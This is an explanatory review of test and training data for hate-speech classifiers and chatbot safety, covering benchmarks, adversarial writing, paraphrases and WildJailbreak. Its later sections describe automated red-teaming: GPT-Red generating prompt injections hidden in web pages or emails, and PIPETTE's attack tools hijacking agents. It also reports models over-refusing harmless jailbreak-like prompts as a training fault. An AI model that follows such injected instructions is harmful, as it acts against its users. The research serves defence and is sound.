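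Smaller tests on real posts can be hard to interpret. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified 97.7% of 133 Bluesky posts correctly. Only three of the posts were hateful. The model caught one of them and wrongly flagged one other post, so a program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy.

An unrepresentative test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an audit of online hate in Singapore, tested eight models on contested posts, where agreement with human labels reached a kappa of only about 0.42. On 89 posts that better represented the whole collection, the best model's labels were 91% accurate. Unlike kappa, accuracy isn't corrected for chance agreement, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but a score from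 hard cases alone is still a poor guide to performance on ordinary ones.

### Prompts for testing chatbots

Safety tests for chatbots have similar problems. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, rely on overt wording that real attackers would avoid. They also found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-duplicates.

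The mix of topics also varies between test sets. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of prompts and found that one focused heavily on privacy, another emphasised self-harm, and the prompts differed in length. These sets can't all match what people type to a chatbot, and the one that emphasises self-harm differs greatly from the WildChat logs, where such messages are very rare.

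This is a fault when someone treats the overall score as an estimate of how often the model fails in use. It can also be useful, because a developer needs many self-harm prompts to find out whether a model handles them safely.

### Checks a team can run

A team can mix real posts with written examples, hide where each came from, and ask people who use the platform which ones they could imagine seeing there. The real posts serve as a baseline, since some of them will seem implausible too. People may not notice every difference, particularly with machine-written text, so this check works best alongside an automatic one.

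**One check is to train a classifier to tell the dataset from real content.** If it does little better than chance, the two are similar in the ways it can detect. If it succeeds easily, the words it relies on may show how they differ. In the meme study, a simple text classifier identified a meme's source correctly 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but it may have relied on junk text from misread captions.

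A synthetic dataset can be useful even if a classifier can easily tell it apart from real content. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) had image generators recreate photographs of bears and big cats. A classifier could tell the real and generated images apart almost perfectly. But when they trained 90 different models on generated images, the models that made fewer mistakes on new generated images generally made fewer on real ones.

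One check is to look for near-duplicates. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in language models, splits each text into overlapping eight-character strings. It then divides the number of strings that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Texts that score at least 0.8 count as redundant. One set of 200 queries contained only 162 that were effectively different, and treating all 200 as independent made the margin of error look about 10% smaller than it was.

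**Adjust test scores for the real mix.** A team can label a random sample of real posts, work out what share of the hate is aimed at each target, and weight its results accordingly:

expected recall = sum of (share of real hate aimed at each target × recall for that target)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of racist posts and 50% of political ones. On a test set where 10% of the hate is political and the rest is racist, its recall is 86%. If 66% were political, as in HateDay's German sample, recall would be 64%. The same reweighting works for types of abuse, but it assumes that the written examples for each target or type are as hard to classify as the real ones.

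Recall and the false positive rate are worth reporting along with precision, because prevalence doesn't directly affect those two rates. Readers can use them with the prevalence on their own platform to estimate precision there.

The final check should be a test on real data, which none of the other checks can replace. Odunlami and colleagues showed why by deliberately training a model on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. The model misclassified as few as 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a model, but no test on generated images could have exposed it.

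The test should use a random sample of recent content from the place where the classifier will run, and the team should not use that sample for training or tuning. Precision takes fairly little work to measure, because the team can run the classifier on real posts and have people label a few hundred of those it flags.

Measuring recall takes a lot of labeling because the posts a classifier misses are scattered among a huge number of harmless ones. The 30,000 random English tweets in the 2026 study contained just 58 hateful ones. If a classifier caught 80% of those, its estimated recall would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. One way to reduce the labeling is to sample posts from every part of the classifier's score range, as *ParsHate* did, but label more of the high-scoring ones and then weight the results to match the full stream.

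## Training on written, sampled and machine-written examples

A dataset can look unlike real content and still train a good classifier, so finding out how useful a source of examples is requires training models on it and comparing them with models trained on other sources. Few experiments have compared several sources under the same conditions. The closest to a comparison of sampled comments, text annotators wrote freely and text they wrote to fool a model dates from 2019.

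### Adding written messages to sampled comments

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted a classifier to detect offensive messages in a chat. They started with a BERT model trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. Crowd workers then wrote two sets of 3,000 offensive messages. They wrote the first set freely, but for the second they had to get each message past the classifier, with two tries per message. The team retrained the classifier after every 1,000 messages in the second set.

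Since all the written messages were offensive, the team added nine harmless messages for each one, taken from small talk between strangers. The team also trained both new classifiers on the Wikipedia comments, so the experiment shows only what written messages add to sampled ones. The table gives F1 for the offensive class.

| Training data | Test on Wikipedia comments | Test on freely written messages | Test on messages written against a model |
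|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 0.833 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Wikipedia and freely written messages | 0.821 | 0.880 | 0.418 |
| Wikipedia and messages written against a model | 0.780 | 0.837 | 0.676 |

The Wikipedia-only classifier scored zero by design, because every offensive message in the adversarial test had been selected for fooling it. The useful comparison in the last column is between the other two rows.

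Each classifier scored best on the kind of test that matched its training data. Training on freely written messages raised the score on such messages by 20 points and lowered the Wikipedia score by only one. Training on adversarial messages, which were written to fool a model, lowered the Wikipedia score by five points, but no other training data prepared the classifier for people trying to get round it. On messages from the third round alone, the classifier trained on free writing scored 0.14 and the one trained on adversarial messages scored 0.60.

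About 18% of the freely written messages contain an obscenity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones, which rely more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

The lower score on Wikipedia comes entirely from false alarms. The classifier trained on adversarial messages caught 86% of the offensive Wikipedia comments, up from 82% for the original classifier, but precision fell from 85% to 71%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, it would catch about 45 more than the original and raise about 205 more false alarms.

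Two features of the experiment probably contributed to this. Workers wrote offensive messages that looked harmless, but nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive. The training data therefore pushed the classifier toward flagging ordinary language, with no examples to counter that. Dinan and colleagues also used each classifier's own kind of written message, rather than Wikipedia comments, to tune how readily it flagged messages. A developer could undo some of the second effect by choosing a new threshold. Correcting the first requires harmless examples that look offensive, like those Vidgen's annotators wrote.

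Writers can also supply conversational context, which single Wikipedia comments lack. In a further round, workers wrote offensive replies to small talk. One reply, "Reading the menu doesn't count", is an insult only because the other person has just said they love to read. Workers got past the classifier 2.9 times out of five on average, up from 1.6 before. A classifier trained on these replies scored 0.66 when given the whole conversation and 0.59 when given only the reply.

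### One round or twenty

Three rounds may be too few to show what adversarial writing can do. Two other experiments compare adversarial with free writing more carefully, one over a single round and the other over twenty. Neither is about safety or was designed to test sampled content, so they can only inform the choice between adversarial and free writing.

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers either to write questions freely about short Wikipedia passages or to try to fool a live model with their questions. Workers in the second group earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for the harder task may be better writers.

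The team then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the same passages. One contained only questions that had fooled the model BERT, one was a random selection of all questions people wrote while trying to fool it, and one contained freely written questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a different model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The first test comes from an earlier adversarial project, and the other three are existing question collections.

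| Training questions | Adversarial test | NewsQA | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 33.8% | 60.0% | 34.1% |
| Written while trying to fool BERT | 21.3% | 39.5% | 65.4% | 38.1% |
| Written freely | 12.8% | 44.0% | 66.4% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on adversarial tests and usually worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on freely written questions than on adversarial ones. DROP was an exception, but it fits the pattern because its creators also had people write questions against a model.

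Questions that fooled the model were usually worse training data than a random selection of questions from the same writers. People trying to fool a model avoid whatever it does well, which leaves gaps in the training data, and keeping only the questions that succeed widens those gaps. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the freely written ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly selected ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Vidgen's team was therefore probably right to keep the entries that its target models classified correctly.

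Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to 23,100 existing questions, which reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. On one of the outside collections, BERT scored 11.3% when trained on the existing questions alone and 13.6% with the freely written ones added. Adding the ones that had fooled it instead lowered the score to 8.7%.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits take many rounds to appear. Their crowd workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. Some wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the team retrained after each round. Each version ran for 20 rounds of 550 sentences. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs without a live model.

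After four rounds, the model trained on free writing was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial sentences kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on sentences written against a changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on free writing. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for free writing, compared with 93.2% for people. The model trained on sentences written against an unchanging target finished between the other two, so retraining the target also helped.

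Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as a freely written one because it took longer to write and check. Over 20 rounds the extra cost was worth it, because adding more freely written sentences had almost stopped improving the model. A team that could afford only four rounds would have got a better model from freely written sentences, at about half the price.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 20-round experiment tested models on the same ten paragraphs that the writers had worked on, with about 700 training sentences per paragraph. On two test sets covering other material, models trained on its adversarial data did no better than models trained on freely written data, or even than the starting model. Many rounds of adversarial writing can cover a small area thoroughly, but neither study found that it makes a model better in general.

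For safety data, this favours spending many rounds on a narrow target, such as one platform's rule about threats, over a few rounds on hate speech as a whole. Even then, the extra rounds may not help. Kirk's emoji project had a narrow target, but its score stopped rising after the first round.

### Paraphrases of real posts

A language model can produce far more text than any group of annotators. One cautious way to use it is to have it reword real posts, in the hope that the meaning and the label stay the same.

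In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had three open language models paraphrase about 30,000 posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. Each paraphrase kept the label of its original. The researchers trained classifiers on the real posts, the paraphrases, or both, and tested them on other posts from the same collection, tweets from a different dataset, and HateCheck. The table shows macro F1 for paraphrases by Mixtral, the largest of the three models.

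| Training data | Same collection | Other tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrases | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Paraphrases that passed an automatic label check | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Models trained on paraphrases did slightly worse than models trained on real posts when tested on the original collection, but far better on the two outside tests, other tweets and HateCheck. Training on a mixture of the two did no worse than real posts on the original collection, and kept about half of the gain on other tweets and most of the gain on HateCheck. The mixture was twice as large as either part, but size can't explain the outside gains, because paraphrases alone produced larger ones.

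The texts are much less impressive than the scores. Two annotators relabelled 3,000 paraphrases, half of them from hateful posts, and almost half of the labels no longer matched the original. Most of these labels changed from hateful to harmless. One angry post had become a request to "kindly halt this conduct". More than a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group the post was about, and references to gender, race and sexuality were lost most often. The annotators correctly identified 87% to 92% of machine-written texts, depending on the model.

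Surprisingly, training data with so many wrong labels helped. Casula and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases have more varied wording and weaken the classifier's reliance on particular slurs. Another possibility is that a classifier trained on polite sentences labelled "hateful" simply flags more text. That would raise its scores on both outside tests, because more than two thirds of HateCheck is hateful and the tweets in the other test are labelled for anything offensive, a broader category than hate. The published scores don't separate false alarms from misses, so they can't show which explanation is right. On a platform where hate is as rare as it was in HateDay, flagging more text could easily make a classifier worse.

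The paraphrases' vocabulary is another reason to expect false alarms. Words such as "woman" and "homosexual" replaced slurs among the words most strongly associated with hate. A classifier trained on the paraphrases can learn to treat ordinary words for groups of people as signs of hate, which is one of the faults that written examples are supposed to correct.

To remove mislabelled paraphrases, the researchers discarded every one whose label disagreed with the prediction of a classifier trained on the real posts. This cut the hateful share of the data from 26% to between 2% and 4%, and nearly all of the improvement on outside tests disappeared. Many of the discarded texts were mislabelled, but the filter left very few hateful examples to train on. Having people correct the labels would keep more of the data but lose some of the savings that made paraphrases attractive.

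### Machine-written prompts for chatbots

*WildTeaming* used jailbreak tactics it found in chat logs to disguise requests in WildJailbreak, a training set for chatbots. Language models wrote all the text in the set.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses in four groups:

- about 50,000 direct harmful requests, with refusals
- about 50,000 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers
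- about 83,000 disguised harmful requests, with refusals
- about 79,000 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers

The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each group. They also trained versions without some of the groups. The table's first column of results uses requests from HarmBench, an outside test, and the other two use new prompts made the same way as the training data.

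| Safety data added | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Refused harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

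Training on direct requests did little to protect the model from disguised ones, and training on disguised requests protected it only partly from direct ones. When the harmless prompts were left out of training, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Dinan's classifier made the same kind of mistake on Wikipedia.

Training on the full dataset also helped against jailbreaks from other sources. The success rate of a set of well-known jailbreaks written by people fell from 66% to 14%. The model's general performance barely changed. It scored slightly lower on one test of chat ability and higher on another. As few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but the researchers needed tens of thousands to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time.

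The second row of the table is better evidence about the responses than about who wrote the prompts, so it doesn't show that machine-written data is better than data from people. The older datasets include HH-RLHF, which has annotator-written prompts, but they record which of two responses an annotator preferred, and *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that the preferred one was often not good enough to imitate. A fair test would pair annotator-written, sampled and machine-written prompts with responses of the same quality, which this experiment didn't do.

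### Attacks by models trained to attack

By 2026, developers were also training models specifically to produce adversarial prompts, rather than only asking existing language models for them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model at OpenAI. The model mainly produces prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in a web page or email that make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for.

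OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked and rewarding the models it attacked for resisting and finishing their task. Because both sides kept learning, the process automated the rounds of writing attacks and retraining models that are otherwise done with human annotators.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), says the company automated red teaming because human red teamers find valuable attacks but can't produce enough of them, or enough different ones, for training. On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases and people succeeded in 13%. The research paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

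OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. To check that the model hadn't just memorised them, the team trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding, out of the attack training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, which is good evidence that machine-written training examples can protect against attacks written by people. However, those attacks were fixed and older than the model, and a person who could keep adjusting their attacks might do better.

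OpenAI reports that general abilities didn't decline and that the model didn't become safer merely by refusing more. But GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't describe an otherwise identical version trained without GPT-Red. It also doesn't compare GPT-Red's attacks with an equal number written by people.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained copies of a model against three attackers: a fixed language model, a fixed one that could test its attacks before submitting them, and one that kept learning. Training against the third produced the most robust model. In the 20-round experiment, people also produced better training data when they wrote against a changing target, so a changing target seems to help both people and language models write better examples.

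The automated attacker also lacked variety, often settling on a narrow class of attacks in early trials against a single defending model. Training it against many different models made it search for each one's particular weaknesses. Kiela's team had used two target models at once for a similar reason.

### When more attacks train a weaker defence

A large collection of successful attacks may contain only a few ideas. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects training. They ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 tasks. They then trained small open models on the successful attacks and tested those models against three new attack methods on 40 tasks from a different benchmark.

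PISmith hijacked the Qwen3-4B agent on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. But after reinforcement learning, the most effective new attack method succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 11 against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

The table shows all four combinations of model and training method. In imitation training, the model learns to copy recordings of an agent doing the task correctly. Each percentage is the share of ordinary tasks, with no attack, that the agent completed. Before any of this training, Qwen completed 62% and Llama 40%.

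| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 hijacks, 55% | 19 hijacks, 61% |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 hijacks, 49% | 5 hijacks, 54% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 hijacks, 30% | 11 hijacks, 26% |
| Llama, imitation | 6 hijacks, 15% | 8 hijacks, 16% |

PISmith's larger collection led to more hijacks in three of the four cases, but outside the first row the gap is only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but not that they usually make it worse.

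The percentages matter because an agent that does very little is hard to hijack. After imitation training, Llama stopped completing most of the ordinary tasks it could do before, which may partly explain why it looks fairly safe. In the first row, the agent with more hijacks was also more useful, so part of that gap may reflect usefulness rather than attack quality.

He and colleagues blame repetition. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by repeatedly rephrasing one strategy. The annotators who wrote "[group] are [insult]" did something similar when they changed only the group.

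To compare the attacks' strategies rather than their wording, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in a collection accounted for a set of new attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. A new tool that earns an extra reward for strategies missing from its collection reached about 0.60. This supports the idea that both older tools keep reusing strategies, though it doesn't explain why one provided better training data than the other.

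Attacks that adapted to the models trained with the full PIPETTE method succeeded at most 10% of the time, and the models remained almost as useful as before. The method also changes how the model trains, so greater variety is not the only possible reason for these results.

### Choosing a mixture

Many of these comparisons change the amount of data along with its source. Casula's mixture was twice the size of each of its parts, and PISmith supplied two thirds more attacks than RL-Hammer. A team deciding which data to pay for has to compare equal amounts. The GAHD researchers did this and found that training on 800 examples from all their rounds worked better than training on 800 from any single round. Training on the full dataset, however, slightly lowered scores on real posts and comments.

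Suppose a team has a classifier trained on sampled posts and could buy more of them, free writing, adversarial writing or paraphrases. It could run a small trial first:

1. Collect 600 examples from each source, half of them harmful, and have the same people check all the labels.
2. Train one classifier for each source by adding its 600 examples to the existing data. Train another with 150 from each source, so that the mixture is also 600.
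3. Repeat every training run at least five times. Casula's scores on HateCheck typically varied by one to three points between runs of the same setup, so a difference of two points from single runs means little.
4. Adjust every classifier to raise the same share of false alarms on real harmless posts. Otherwise the one that flags most will look best on any test that is full of hate.
5. Test them all on a random sample of recent posts and, separately, on adversarial examples by writers who contributed nothing to the training data.

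The trial should also include a smaller size, such as 300 examples. In the 20-round experiment, free writing would have looked best in any comparison that stopped after four rounds. If one source is still improving between 300 and 600 examples while another has levelled off, the first may be the better choice for a large project, even if its results at 600 are slightly worse.

Datasets of the same size can differ in cost. If adversarial examples cost twice as much as freely written ones, the fair comparison for a fixed budget is 300 adversarial examples against 600 freely written ones. Similarly, the cost of sampled posts should include paying people to read the harmless posts they go through to find harmful ones.

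Once a mixture looks promising, the team can remove one source at a time and replace it with more examples from the others. If the scores don't change, the removed source adds nothing the others don't already provide. *WildTeaming* got its most useful results from this kind of test, because a score for harmful prompts alone would not have shown how many harmless ones the model refused.

The results will often point in different directions, and the choice then depends on how many harmful posts come from people trying to evade the filter. Imagine that free writing gives a classifier 66% recall on ordinary harmful posts and 30% on evasive ones, while adversarial writing gives 61% and 50%. If one harmful post in 20 is evasive, overall recall is:

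free writing: 0.95 × 66% + 0.05 × 30% = 64.2%

adversarial writing: 0.95 × 61% + 0.05 × 50% = 60.5%

Free writing is the better choice here until evasive posts make up a fifth of the total. A simple average of the two test scores would have put adversarial writing ahead by more than seven points. The share of evasive posts is hard to measure and tends to rise once a filter is in use, because people whose posts it blocks look for wording that gets through. The team therefore needs to check that share again after launch, using both posts that users report and posts that the classifier flags.
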